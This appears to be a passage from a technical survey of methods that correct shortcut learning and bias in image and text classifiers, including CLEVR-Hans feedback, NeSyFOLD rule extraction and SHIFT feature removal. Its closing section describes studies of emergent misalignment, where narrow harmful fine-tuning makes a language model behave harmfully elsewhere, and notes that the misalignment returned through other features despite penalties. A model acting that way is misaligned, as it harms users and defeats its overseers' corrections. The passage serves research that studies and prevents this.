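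Visual feedback was more useful on CLEVR-Hans7, where it raised accuracy on the same class from 43% to 73%. With more classes, large grey cubes appear in more scenes that do not belong to class 1, and Stammer and colleagues suggest that this makes the network less likely to rely on grey from the start. Marking the right objects may then be enough to make the network use the cylinder as well. Feedback on heat maps can therefore help with a confounder of this kind, even though it cannot specify the colour.

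The object-based model was more accurate even without feedback, but its accuracy still fell by 17 points between validation and test on CLEVR-Hans3. Its second module received named attributes but still relied on the wrong ones. Symbolic feedback cut the drop to about 9 points.

However, the simulated user behind the 91.3% result marked exactly the attributes in the true class rule, which is far more information than an instruction to ignore grey. Anyone who could do that could also write down the class rules and apply them directly to the object table, without training a second module. The result is good evidence that the penalty changes what the model relies on, but it does not show how much a user with partial knowledge would achieve.

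Part of the remaining error came from the first module. When Stammer and colleagues gave the second module the true object tables, its test accuracy after feedback was nearly perfect. Yet the first module's own tables had been good enough for 100% accuracy on the validation images. So its mistakes seem to have mattered mainly when the familiar confounders were missing.

The importance scores also moved closer to the true rules on test images, with the error falling by 73% on CLEVR-Hans3 and 54% on CLEVR-Hans7. In the two CLEVR-Hans7 classes that require counting, it fell by only 29%. Stammer and colleagues suspect that the second module is poor at counting, which marking more attributes would not fix.

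### One rule for every image

Marking explanations image by image is tedious, so the method also accepts rules that cover a whole class or the whole data set. Stammer and colleagues tested a global rule that grey should never affect a prediction, which is closer to what a real user might say. They applied it using the negative penalty described above.

On class 1, Stammer and colleagues report that test accuracy rose from 53.0% to 83.6%. Accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. They describe this as a substantial advantage for class 1 and a minor one overall, but the two results together imply a loss elsewhere. The overall figures are balanced accuracies, meaning that they average the accuracies of the three classes. One can therefore work out the average for classes 2 and 3:

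Before the rule: (3 × 81.71 − 52.98) / 2 = 96.1%

After the rule: (3 × 83.26 − 83.59) / 2 = 83.1%

The other two classes lost 13 points on average. If their scores had not changed, the improvement in class 1 would have raised the overall figure by about 10 points instead of 1.6.

The appendix allows only a partial check. For the model without feedback, it gives accuracies of 92% and 99% on classes 2 and 3, and their average of 95.5% is close to the calculated 96.1%. Its figure for class 1 is 72%, far from the calculated 53.0%, probably because the appendix shows a single run. It has no class-by-class results for the model trained with the grey rule, so the fall to 83.1% is supported only by the calculation. With the rule, the standard deviation of overall accuracy across runs also rose from 3.1 to 6.5 points, so a few bad runs may account for much of the loss.

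Still, class 1 could be corrected without that loss. In the appendix, the model given the full class rules got 84% of class 1 right, about the same as the model given the grey rule, and 99% and 100% of the other two classes.

The paper does not explain the side effect, but the training data suggest a possible cause. Every class 1 scene in training contained a large grey cube, so the model could rule out class 1 for any scene without one. The rule specifies only what to ignore, so the model could give up this clue without learning to look for the cylinder instead. It would then assign some scenes from the other classes to class 1.

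The rule also has a loophole. Since every object has exactly one colour, a cube that is none of the seven other colours must be grey. The model could therefore still rely on grey without using the "grey" column, much as the hypothetical classifier described by Bontempelli and colleagues moved its reliance on a yellow square from one concept to another. Forbidding all the colour columns would close the loophole, but then the model could not recognise the blue and yellow spheres of class 3.

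Broad corrections have caused similar damage in other systems. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that suppress a harmful feature inside a trained network without retraining it. Suppressing the feature for every input tends to reduce performance. Applying the correction only under certain conditions reduced this loss while keeping reliance on the feature low, both on artificial bird images and on photographs of skin lesions. The equivalent here would be a rule about grey that applies only to class 1. Stammer and colleagues' method allows such a rule, but they report no test of it.

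### What the experiments took for granted

In the experiments, a program that always had the correct rule supplied all the feedback, and no people took part. The first module had learned from fully labelled scenes of the same kind, and Stammer and colleagues assumed that its output was nearly perfect. They expected similar results on real photographs but did not test any.

They also knew the confounder in advance because they had put it there. A real user would see "large", "grey" and "cube" in the explanation and would have to decide which of them did not belong. The training images could not settle this, because "large grey cube and large cylinder" fits all of them as well as the true rule does. The user would have to know from elsewhere that colour is irrelevant to the class. Researchers have used text classifiers to study whether people can spot a confounder that nobody has told them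 about.

### Concepts without labels, and rules without feedback

A later paper from Stammer's group, *Neural Concept Binder* (2024), removes the need for labelled attributes. A network first learns to encode and redraw unlabelled images, storing each object's properties in separate blocks of numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups similar values within each block, and each group becomes a concept with a code such as H5. To find out what H5 means, a person can look at examples of it, or put it into another object's encoding and see how the redrawn image changes. The person can then merge two concepts, delete one or add a new one.

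These concepts do not always match the words people would use. A classifier trained to recognise large grey cubes relied on five of them. A person who examined the examples interpreted one as "large", three as different versions of "grey", and one as covering both red and grey. The classifier had in effect learned to recognise a large grey object, not specifically a cube. Anyone who wants to remove grey from such a model has to find all four concepts that involve it, and deleting the mixed one also discards some information about red.

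The paper repeats the grey experiment on scenes with a single object. Accuracy was 99.2% on validation images, where large cubes in class 1 were always grey, and 79.3% on test images, where they could be any colour. Penalising the classifier's use of grey reduced the problem considerably. Setting the grey concepts to zero and retraining the classifier worked better still, and it avoided having to balance a second penalty against the training error. This is the same kind of correction as removing the opponent in Pong, and it was safe because no class in the test depended on grey. The comparison used only one trained model, and the feedback was simulated.

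The effect of revising concepts also depends on who revises them. *Neural Concept Binder* tested revisions on Sudoku puzzles in which pictures of objects replace the digits, so one misread picture can make a puzzle unsolvable. In the harder version, with five example pictures per digit, the solver completed 26.6% of the puzzles before any revision. A program with access to the objects' true attributes, used to simulate a human editor, raised this to 44.8%. GPT-4, an older language model, lowered it to 21.8% because it described the objects inconsistently and so deleted or merged too many concepts. GPT-4's edits helped when there was only one example per digit. The results varied widely among the three trained models.

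Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, use these unlabelled concepts in a system that needs no feedback about confounders. One network selects a few concepts that support the right class, and another selects concepts meant to mislead. A classifier sees only the selected concepts and has to avoid a wrong answer in both cases. They report that this reduces reliance on shortcuts, although they did not design it for that purpose. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) instead links concepts to example images that a person can inspect. Correcting the choice of example can fix several related concepts at once, which made edits more effective on bird photographs and coloured digits. The paper did not compare its edits with other methods' edits on CLEVR-Hans.

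Other groups have also found that naming the objects is not enough. In *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025), an object-based neural model again lost accuracy between validation and test on CLEVR-Hans3 and on a modified CLEVR-Hans7. A plain network in that paper reached 48.7% on the CLEVR-Hans3 test, compared with 70.3% in the original study, so results from different set-ups are hard to compare.

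Replacing the second module with a program that learns explicit logical rules seems to help more. According to *Abductive Logical Rule Induction by Bridging Inductive Logic Programming and Multimodal Large* (2025), one such rule learner, NEUMANN, avoids the confounders when it has carefully designed background knowledge. A person then supplies knowledge of the task before training instead of giving feedback afterwards. Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel (2026), in *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual*, also pass object attributes to a separate rule learner, and label the attributes in only 1–15% of the training images. On CLEVR-Hans3 and CLEVR-Hans7, they report accuracies competitive with those of systems that train perception and reasoning together.

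## Reading rules out of an image classifier and retraining it

In the grey-cube experiments, the classifier received a table of named attributes, so a person could point to the entry for "grey". Most image networks have no such table, so finding out what one relies on requires naming its filters and working out how they lead to an answer. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) automates this by turning a trained network into an ordered list of rules about what is in the picture. A later system from the same group, NeSyBiCor, lets a person object to a concept in those rules and then retrains the network to avoid it.

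### From filters to rules

NeSyFOLD analyzes only the network's last layer of filters, which tend to respond to whole objects or large parts of them. It works in four steps.

The program first records how strongly each filter responds to each training image. A filter produces one number for every position in the image. The program squares these numbers, adds them up and takes the square root. A filter with the values 3, 4, 0 and 0 gets a strength of 5, and so does one with 2.5 in all four positions. The strength therefore does not show where the filter responded, or whether the response was concentrated in one place.

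The second step turns each strength into 0 or 1. Filter *k* counts as active if its strength exceeds its own threshold:

θ*ₖ* = α · (mean strength of filter *k*) + γ · (standard deviation of its strength)

In the experiments, α was 0.6 and γ was 0.7. A filter with a mean strength of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 therefore has a threshold of 8.8. This filter can count as active even when its response is below average, so a 1 does not mean that it responded strongly.

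The result is a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each image and a column for each filter. In the third step, a rule learner called FOLD-SE-M uses the table to learn rules with exceptions, like "a bird flies unless it is a penguin". It adds conditions to a rule until the rule covers many images of one class and few images of other classes. It then learns exceptions that exclude the images the rule wrongly covers. The rules form an ordered list, and the first one that applies to an image decides its class.

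At this stage, a condition is only a number, such as "filter 54 is active". The last step gives names to the filters that appear in the rules. The program takes the ten images to which a filter responds most strongly, from a set in which people have outlined and labelled the objects. It keeps the region where the filter is active and scores each concept *c*:

score(*c*) = (pixels in the region that belong to *c*) / (all pixels in the region)

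It adds up the scores over the ten images and rescales them. The name includes every concept whose score is within a chosen margin of the highest. If "cabinets" scores 0.5, "door" 0.4 and "drawer" 0.1, a margin of 0.1 gives the name "cabinets1_door1". The digits distinguish filters that would otherwise share a name, such as sky1 and sky2.

Bau and colleagues divided the overlap between the region and the concept by the total area the two cover. NeSyFOLD divides it by the area of the region alone. If a filter responds to a small patch inside a large sky, "sky" scores 1 under NeSyFOLD's formula and near 0 under the older one. A filter can therefore easily be named after a sky, wall or floor, even if it responds to something more specific.

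Padalkar and colleagues checked the names by hand on test images, counting a name as correct if at least one of its concepts was visible in the region where the filter was active. Names were correct more often with a wider margin, but widening it also puts more concepts into each name.

### How well the rules describe the network

NeSyFOLD can use the rules to replace the network's final layers, or to describe a network that still classifies images itself. When the rules replace the layers, a person can correct the system by editing a rule. When they only describe the network, editing them doesn't change it, and they are useful for debugging only if they describe it well. The usual measure of how well they do is fidelity, the share of images on which the rules and the network give the same answer.

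Padalkar and colleagues measured fidelity on photographs from Places, a large collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, and on German traffic signs.

| Classes | Fidelity (%) | Accuracy of the rules (%) | Accuracy of the network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 93 | 92 | 97 |
| 3 kinds of room | 85 | 84 | 94 |
| 5 kinds of room | 67 | 64 | 85 |
| 10 kinds of room | 46 | 42 | 70 |
| 43 traffic signs | 75 | 75 | 98 |

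They blame the second step for the decline. With more classes, more filters have to carry information about them, and more of that information is lost when the filters' strengths are converted to zeros and ones. They also tried Elite BackProp, a training method that concentrates each class in a few filters. It raised fidelity to 85% on the traffic signs, with wide variation between runs, but only to 49% on the ten kinds of room. The rules and the network therefore disagree about more than half of the room images, so an error in those rules gives little reason to think that the network makes it too.

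High fidelity also has a limit, because it measures only whether the rules and the network give the same answers, not whether they do so for the same reasons. If every photograph of a desert road shows both sky and sand, a rule that relies on the sky can agree perfectly with a network that relies on the sand.

### Pushing filters away from the sky

One of the networks had learned to tell desert roads from streets. With any further conditions left out, the second rule extracted from it was:

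target(X, "desert road") :- sky1(X)

This means image X shows a desert road if the filter sky1 is active. It applies only to images that the first rule has not classified. The rule makes some sense, since a desert has few buildings to hide the sky. But it could fail on photographs taken from another angle or in different weather, and a person would prefer that the network relied on the ground.

*A Neurosymbolic Framework for Bias Correction in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues, 2025) introduced NeSyBiCor to make such changes. A person reads the rules and lists undesired and desired concepts for each class. For "desert road", sky and building were undesired, while ground, sand and desert were desired. For "bedroom", wall and floor were undesired and bed was desired.

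The program then turns each concept into a vector, a list of numbers that training can use. For "sky", it takes the filters that have "sky" in their names and count towards "desert road" in the rules, here sky1 and sky2. For each filter, it takes the ten images that activate the filter most, lists the filter's responses at all positions as a vector for each image, and averages the ten vectors. It then averages the results for sky1 and sky2 to get the vector for "sky". A concept that matches no filter in the rules gets no vector.

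Retraining minimises the ordinary classification error plus a second term:

*L* = *L*(label) + Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* [ λ₁ · Σ*ᵤ* cos(*rᵢⱼ*, *u*) − λ₂ · Σ*ᵥ* cos(*rᵢⱼ*, *v*) ]

Here *rᵢⱼ* is the vector of filter *j*'s responses to image *i*, *u* runs over the vectors of the undesired concepts, and *v* over those of the desired ones. The cosine is 1 when two vectors have the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, so the loss rises when a filter's response resembles an undesired concept and falls when it resembles a desired one. This penalty acts on the filters themselves, unlike the one used by Stammer and colleagues, which acts on how much an attribute matters to the answer. Padalkar and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.05 and λ₂ to 0.001, which gives similarity to undesired concepts fifty times the weight of similarity to desired ones.

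A vector computed once at the start soon becomes outdated. Suppose sky1 responds to clear blue sky and sky2 to evening sky. Retraining pushes filters away from both, but another filter may begin to respond to dense clouds, which separate desert roads from streets just as well. The original vector does not cover clouds, so the penalty has little effect on the new filter. Filters can also develop later for undesired concepts that had none at the start. The program therefore extracts new rules from the partly retrained network every five epochs (passes through the training data), computes new vectors and averages them with the old ones. Retraining takes 50 epochs in total.

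A filter's vector has one entry for each position in the image, so the vector for "sky" mainly records where the sky filters respond, which is usually near the top. A filter for treetops or roofs may produce a similar vector. The penalty in the loss may therefore discourage responses to the upper part of the picture, whatever is there. Heat maps had the same weakness with the coloured digits.

The other difficulty is that the formula applies to every filter and every image, whatever the class. In the set with desert roads, forest roads and streets, "building" is undesired for both kinds of road but desired for streets, and "tree" is undesired for streets but desired for forest roads. If the vectors for the two purposes are similar, the larger weight determines the result, and filters move away from a concept that is desired for one class. The conflict does not always arise, since a concept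 gets a vector for a class only if the rules use it to support that class. This set of classes gave one of the best results.

### Six sets of scenes

Padalkar and colleagues tested the method on six sets of two or three classes from Places, with 4,000 training and 1,000 test photographs per class. They extracted rules before and after retraining, then checked whether the rule that classified each training image involved an undesired concept. In each cell of the table, the first number is from before retraining and the second is from after. A predicate is a named condition such as sky1.

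| Classes | Decided through an undesired concept (%) | Accuracy of the rules (%) | Fidelity (%) | Distinct predicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 11 → 0 | 92 → 93 | 92 → 88 | 14 → 4 |
| Desert road, street | 46 → 0 | 97 → 97 | 97 → 96 | 9 → 4 |
| Desert road, highway | 46 → 36 | 86 → 86 | 91 → 77 | 18 → 6 |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 66 → 47 | 86 → 78 | 87 → 74 | 24 → 7 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 36 → 1 | 91 → 93 | 93 → 86 | 16 → 6 |
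| Desert road, driveway, highway | 67 → 29 | 79 → 74 | 82 → 78 | 30 → 12 |
| Average | 45 → 19 | 89 → 87 | 90 → 83 | 18.5 → 6.5 |

The new rules for desert roads and streets no longer mention the sky. The only predicate that counts towards "desert road" is ground1_road1, a filter that responds to certain patches of ground and road. According to Padalkar and colleagues, "sand" would have been a better name than "ground", but the available labels did not allow it.

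Results varied widely around the average. In three sets, reliance on undesired concepts almost disappeared without reducing accuracy. With bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, the rules still classified 47% of images through an undesired concept, and their accuracy fell by 8 points. Padalkar and colleagues suggest that filters have more difficulty finding alternatives when there are more classes, but the rules became slightly more accurate for desert roads, forest roads and streets, which are also three classes. The choice of undesired concepts may matter more. For the indoor scenes they were walls, floors and cabinets, which appear in many indoor photographs. The naming formula also favours large surfaces such as walls and floors, so some filters may have kept an undesired name while responding to something more useful.

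Filters that stopped detecting an undesired concept did not always start detecting a desired one. After retraining, the share of images classified using a desired concept fell from 47% to 29% for desert roads and highways, and from 82% to 60% for bathrooms and bedrooms. The rules classified the other 40% of bathroom and bedroom images using concepts listed as neither desired nor undesired. Padalkar and colleagues consider this acceptable because the main aim is to avoid the undesired concepts, and it did not reduce accuracy for bathrooms and bedrooms.

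The user chooses the concepts, and a bad choice can harm the classifier. If someone listed "bed" as undesired, retraining would push the filters away from the feature that best identifies a bedroom. Padalkar and colleagues expect accuracy to drop in such cases and leave a safeguard to later work.

### Checking the correction with the same tool

Padalkar and colleagues conclude that NeSyBiCor corrects the biases of these networks. Their main evidence is the fall from 45% to 19%, but that figure comes from the same extraction and naming procedure that the retraining used to choose its targets. A filter can stop being counted because it no longer responds to the sky, but also because it gets a different name or no longer appears in the rules while the network continues to use it.

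The figure is harder to interpret because the rule sets also shrank, and a rule with fewer conditions has fewer chances to include an undesired one. Nor does having fewer predicates show that the concept lists worked. In the NeSyFOLD experiments, Elite BackProp also reduced the predicates for desert roads, forest roads and streets from 16 to 6, without any listed concepts. Padalkar and colleagues compare the networks only before and after their own method. It would be useful to retrain the same networks with Elite BackProp and count how many images the new rules decided through undesired concepts. Shorter rules probably do not explain the whole improvement. In the two best outdoor sets, the share of images decided through desired concepts rose from 57% to 99% and from 47% to 95% after retraining.

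The definition of an undesired concept also leaves a gap. A concept violates the user's wishes only if it counts in favour of a class, so a condition such as "not sky1" is allowed. But consider two ordered lists of rules for a choice between two classes:

- Desert road if sky1 is active, otherwise street.
- Street if sky1 is not active, otherwise desert road.

They give the same answer for every image and depend equally on the sky, but only the first counts the sky as evidence for "desert road". The corrected rules for desert roads and streets do not rely on this gap, since they contain no sky predicate, but the definition permits it.

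Fidelity fell in all six sets. After retraining, the rules and the network disagreed on an average of 17% of the test images, compared with 10% before. For bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, they disagreed on 26%. The rules therefore describe the network less accurately after retraining, which is when they are needed as evidence that it has changed. The network's final layers still receive the responses of all the filters at full precision, while the rules use an average of six or seven, each reduced to 0 or 1, so information about the sky could survive in what the rules leave out.

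This objection is much weaker if the rules replace the final layers, because the rules then make the decision and a person can see which filters they use. Padalkar and colleagues describe the system this way, and the accuracies in their comparison are those of the rules. However, the rules are less accurate than the original network. In the NeSyFOLD experiments, the network classified 94% of bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens correctly, while the corrected rules classified 78% correctly.

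Whether the correction holds on new inputs is largely unknown. The accuracy and fidelity figures come from test images, but the share of decisions made through undesired concepts comes from the training images, and all the photographs are from the same collection. Padalkar and colleagues suggest that a loss of accuracy on this collection could mean a gain on photographs from elsewhere, but they did not test any. They also report only one value for each result, with no spread across runs. In the earlier NeSyFOLD experiments, the accuracy of the rules for the three kinds of room varied by about 3 points between runs, so the average loss of 2 points may be chance variation, though the loss of 8 probably is not.

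To settle the question about the sky, one could take the photographs in which people have already outlined it, replace it with another sky or a plain colour, and see whether the network's answers change. This would be a fairly direct test of the network, since it wouldn't rely on the names of the filters. Delfosse and colleagues did something similar when they hid the opponent from the Pong agents.

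### Rules for vision transformers

NeSyFOLD depends on filters that respond to a limited part of the image. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and let each patch exchange information with all the others. This produces a single summary vector that mixes many concepts. *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) adapts the method to these models under the name NeSyViT.

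They remove the transformer's final classification layer and put in a layer of 128 neurons whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Three terms in the training loss make these outputs suitable for rules. One pulls together the outputs for images of the same class and pushes apart those for different classes. Another keeps most outputs close to 0, so that only a few neurons are active for any image, as in a sparse autoencoder. The third is the entropy of each output *z*:

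−[*z* log *z* + (1 − *z*) log(1 − *z*)]

This is largest at *z* = 0.5 and approaches zero as *z* approaches 0 or 1. Minimising it pushes the outputs towards 0 or 1, so rounding them loses little information. NeSyFOLD, in contrast, applies its thresholds to a network that wasn't trained this way.

The rules no longer reduce accuracy much. NeSyViT averaged 98% on the seven data sets that Padalkar and colleagues had used to test NeSyFOLD, compared with 93% for an ordinary vision transformer. On the ten kinds of room, it reached 94%, compared with 76% for the ordinary transformer. It did slightly worse only on the traffic signs, with 98% against 99%. The rule sets had about 12 conditions on average, a third as many as those from NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp. Padalkar and Gupta trained the ordinary transformer with a different loss, so the gain may come from the training and not from the rules.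 But there is no longer a fidelity gap, because the rules are the only classifier.

The names are still a problem. For bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, three rules are enough for 99% accuracy:

1. The image shows a bedroom if "bed1" is active.
2. Otherwise, it shows a bathroom if "water_cooler1_tray1_refrigerator1_range1" is not active.
3. Otherwise, it shows a kitchen if "refrigerator2" is active.

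The second rule makes more sense given the order of the rules. Once the first rule removes the bedrooms, a room without kitchen equipment is probably a bathroom. Padalkar and Gupta found that the first neuron responded consistently to beds, but the other two responded to mixtures of things. They conclude that the automatic names can mislead, and recommend inspecting heat maps for the few neurons that appear in the rules.

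They have not yet tried to correct a vision transformer as NeSyBiCor corrects a convolutional network. The neurons' names would have to improve first, as their rules for ten kinds of room illustrate. One rule classifies an image as a home office if "bed1" is active and no earlier rule has applied. A person reading this would probably list "bed" as undesired for home offices. But the rule for bedrooms uses the same neuron, so pushing the neuron away from whatever it responds to could make the network worse at recognizing bedrooms as well.

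## People switching off learned features in text classifiers

The automatic names in NeSyFOLD's rules were often unreliable. With text, an editor can judge a feature without a name by reading the words that activate it. In the systems described here, people go through a network's learned features one at a time and switch off those that look irrelevant. This involves little or no formal inference. The only symbolic part is a list of features marked "keep" or "remove", so the correction depends entirely on the judgement of whoever marked them.

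### Word clouds and a mask

In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) worked with small convolutional networks that classify texts. Each filter in such a network slides over the text, scoring two, three or four adjacent words at a time, and its highest score becomes one feature. Each network had 30 features, and its last layer added them up using a separate set of weights for each class.

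For each feature, FIND collects the highest-scoring phrases from the training texts and shows them as a word cloud, with larger type for higher scores. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his". In the main experiments, ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, said which class each cloud fitted, or that it could be either. FIND then compared the majority answer with the class that the network's weights favoured, and disabled the feature if the two differed:

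*p* = softmax((*W* ⊙ *Q*) *f* + *b*)

Here *f* holds the feature values, *W* the weights and *b* a constant for each class, and softmax turns the class scores into probabilities. *Q* starts as a table of ones the same size as *W*, and ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. Setting a column of *Q* to zero cuts off that feature for every class. The last layer is then retrained on the original data while the filters stay fixed. This counts as a repair because it changes which features the network can use.

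Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues first checked whether workers could judge features. They used the workers' scores to sort the features into the best, middle and worst ten. On restaurant reviews, disabling the best ten lowered macro F1 (an accuracy-like score averaged over the classes) from 0.732 to 0.676, while disabling the worst ten raised it to 0.743. On product reviews, disabling the worst ten lowered it slightly, from 0.829 to 0.821. The workers could therefore tell useful features from poor ones. In a different type of network, the bidirectional LSTM, disabling the middle ten did more harm than disabling the best ten, probably because the word clouds did not describe its features accurately.

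### Surgeons, nurses and abusive messages

The goal of the next experiment was to reduce gender bias. One classifier used short biographies to label people as surgeons or nurses, and it often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. Another detected abusive messages and tended to label harmless texts about women as abusive. Workers were firmly instructed not to treat gender words as evidence for either class.

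To measure the bias, the experiment compared error rates for texts that mention men or women with the overall rate:

FPED = Σ*ₜ* |FPR − FPR*ₜ*|

FPR is the share of negative examples that the classifier wrongly labels positive, and FPR*ₜ* is the same share for texts that mention group *t*. FNED is the corresponding sum for positive examples that the classifier wrongly labels negative. Lower sums mean less bias. The table gives averages over three networks.

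| Task | Who edited | Features disabled, of 30 | Macro F1 | FPED | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse | Nobody | 0 | 0.950 | 0.250 | 0.338 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Workers | 11.3 | 0.934 | 0.163 | 0.149 |
| Surgeon or nurse | One annotator | 12 | 0.933 | 0.118 | 0.085 |
| Abusive messages | Nobody | 0 | 0.783 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Abusive messages | Workers | 12 | 0.770 | 0.303 | 0.220 |
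| Abusive messages | One annotator | 18 | 0.743 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

The workers' edits substantially reduced bias in the biography classifier with little loss of accuracy, but they increased bias in the abuse classifier. In both tasks, the workers had kept features that mixed gender with something relevant, such as "his surgical expertise" or "these girls are terrible". Retraining may have added to the bias by giving these mixed features more weight once others were switched off, though the paper does not test this.

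Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then asked one annotator to disable every feature whose prominent phrases contained a gender word, even if the phrases were also relevant to the task. This reduced the bias in both classifiers, but the abuse classifier's macro F1 fell by four points. Disabling a feature to remove a harmful pattern also removes any useful pattern that the feature detects.

A third experiment gives the best evidence that people can find a confounder without being told what it is. The classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, and many of its features for "atheism" responded to people's names, such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider. The workers only had to say which class each word cloud fitted, and a cloud of names fits neither. Their answers disabled 14.3 features on average. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on other newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to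 0.799 on web pages about the same subjects, where the names were useless. The correction therefore carried over to a new source of text. The grey-cube and desert-road experiments did not test this kind of transfer.

The gain was much smaller for a sentiment classifier trained on clothing reviews. The workers' answers disabled six features, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appeared in positive reviews. Macro F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.701 on music reviews. Most of this classifier's features were already relevant, so there was less to correct.

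### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Sparse autoencoders may avoid the problem of mixed features, since they are designed to separate a network's activations into features that each respond to one thing. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used them in a method called SHIFT. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses.

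The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could fit the labels equally well by learning gender or profession. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

SHIFT starts by finding the features that matter to the classifier. For each feature, it estimates how much the error on a biography *x* would change if the feature were set to zero:

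effect = *m*(*x* | feature = 0) − *m*(*x*), where *m* = −log P(correct label)

The estimate uses gradients because running the model again for every feature would take too long. Sixty-seven features had large estimated effects. For each one, Marks and colleagues looked at the texts that activated it most and the words whose probabilities changed most when it was removed. They set to zero the 55 features they judged irrelevant to profession, including one that responded to female-related words in biographies of women. They kept the others, such as one for "RN" and "nurse". An optional last step retrains the linear classifier on the same biased data.

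The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on the balanced test data. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50 is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Classifier limited to 20 keyword concepts | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
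| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The original classifier had mostly learned gender. After SHIFT with retraining, it was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data. The retraining used the same biographies from which the classifier had learned to rely on gender, yet the reliance did not return. Marks and colleagues' choice of features also did better on the worst group than an automatic choice with access to balanced labels.

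They had planned to run the same procedure on ordinary neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Outside raters gave the autoencoder features from this task an average of 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for neurons. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety who had no part in deciding which features to remove.

Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove unintended signals without knowing in advance what they are. This experiment doesn't test that, because they built the data set around gender and did all the judging themselves. Someone who hadn't been told about the problem might have found it in the list of features, since so many of them plainly concern pronouns and names.

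The task may also have been too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that SHIFT could succeed on it even if the autoencoder's features only detected particular words. In the critique's own test, on a different model, a classifier trained on the biased data after gender-related words were deleted reached 92.7% accuracy on the unbiased data, compared with 89% for one trained on unbiased data from the start. Deleting words requires already knowing that gender is the problem, whereas a list of features could reveal it. Still, the comparison shows that SHIFT's high accuracy is weak evidence that it could remove a confounder with no obvious vocabulary.

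### Replacing the judge with a formula

Later work turned SHIFT into a benchmark for autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human judge with automatic selection. One version trains a second classifier to predict gender and removes the *n* features that matter most to it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the removal achieves:

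*S* = (*A*_abl − *A*_base) / (*A*_oracle − *A*_base)

*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for autoencoders, includes a measure called Spurious Correlation Removal. It divides the accuracy gained by removing features by the gap between the original accuracy and that of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. For Marks and colleagues' result without retraining, this gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

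Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found serious problems with this measure. On a standard autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2b, the average score was 0.17 when the test removed 10 features and 0.35 when it removed 500. With 500, scores fell as autoencoders received more training, which would imply that training makes them worse. On artificial data that Chanin built with known true features, better autoencoders tended to score lower when the test removed many features. He concludes that nobody should use the measure to evaluate autoencoders.

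This finding applies to the automatic measure, so it does not overturn the original result with human judges. But the benchmark cannot support the claim that removing features works well in general, or show which autoencoder would give an editor the best features.

### Removing features during fine-tuning

FIND and SHIFT remove features after the network has learned to use them. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) instead blocked features during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task), so that a language model would never learn to rely on them. They did this by removing chosen directions from the model's activations.

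More recent studies apply it to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow harmful task, such as giving bad financial advice, also starts to behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, compared a model before and after such training to find the autoencoder features that had changed most. They then checked which of these could cause the harmful behaviour when strengthened in the original model and reduce it when weakened in the changed one. While training a fresh copy, they added a penalty for moving those features in the harmful direction:

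*L* = *L*(task) + λ · mean of [ Σ*ₖ* max(0, *zₖ* − *zₖ*⁰)² + Σ*ⱼ* max(0, *zⱼ*⁰ − *zⱼ*)² ]

Here *z* is a feature's activation in the model being trained, and *z*⁰ is its activation in the original model. The first sum covers features that rise with misalignment, and the second covers those that fall. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the harmful direction, so the model is otherwise free to learn its task.

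Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested this on six kinds of narrow training. On average, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93%, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. But with much longer training, the misalignment could return. Their evidence suggests that the model began to use other features or layers for the same purpose. Padalkar and colleagues had a similar worry about their filters, which might respond to clouds instead after being pushed away from the sky.

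*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports an even larger effect from complete removal. At every step of fine-tuning, it subtracted the part of the model's activations that lay along a small set of directions. The rate of broad misalignment was 0.0%, compared with 27.5% when it removed the same number of random directions. The unedited model gave misaligned answers in 58 of 83 groups of questions, and the edited model gave none. The paper notes that this pattern would fit either the removal of a shared cause or a general improvement in the model's behaviour.

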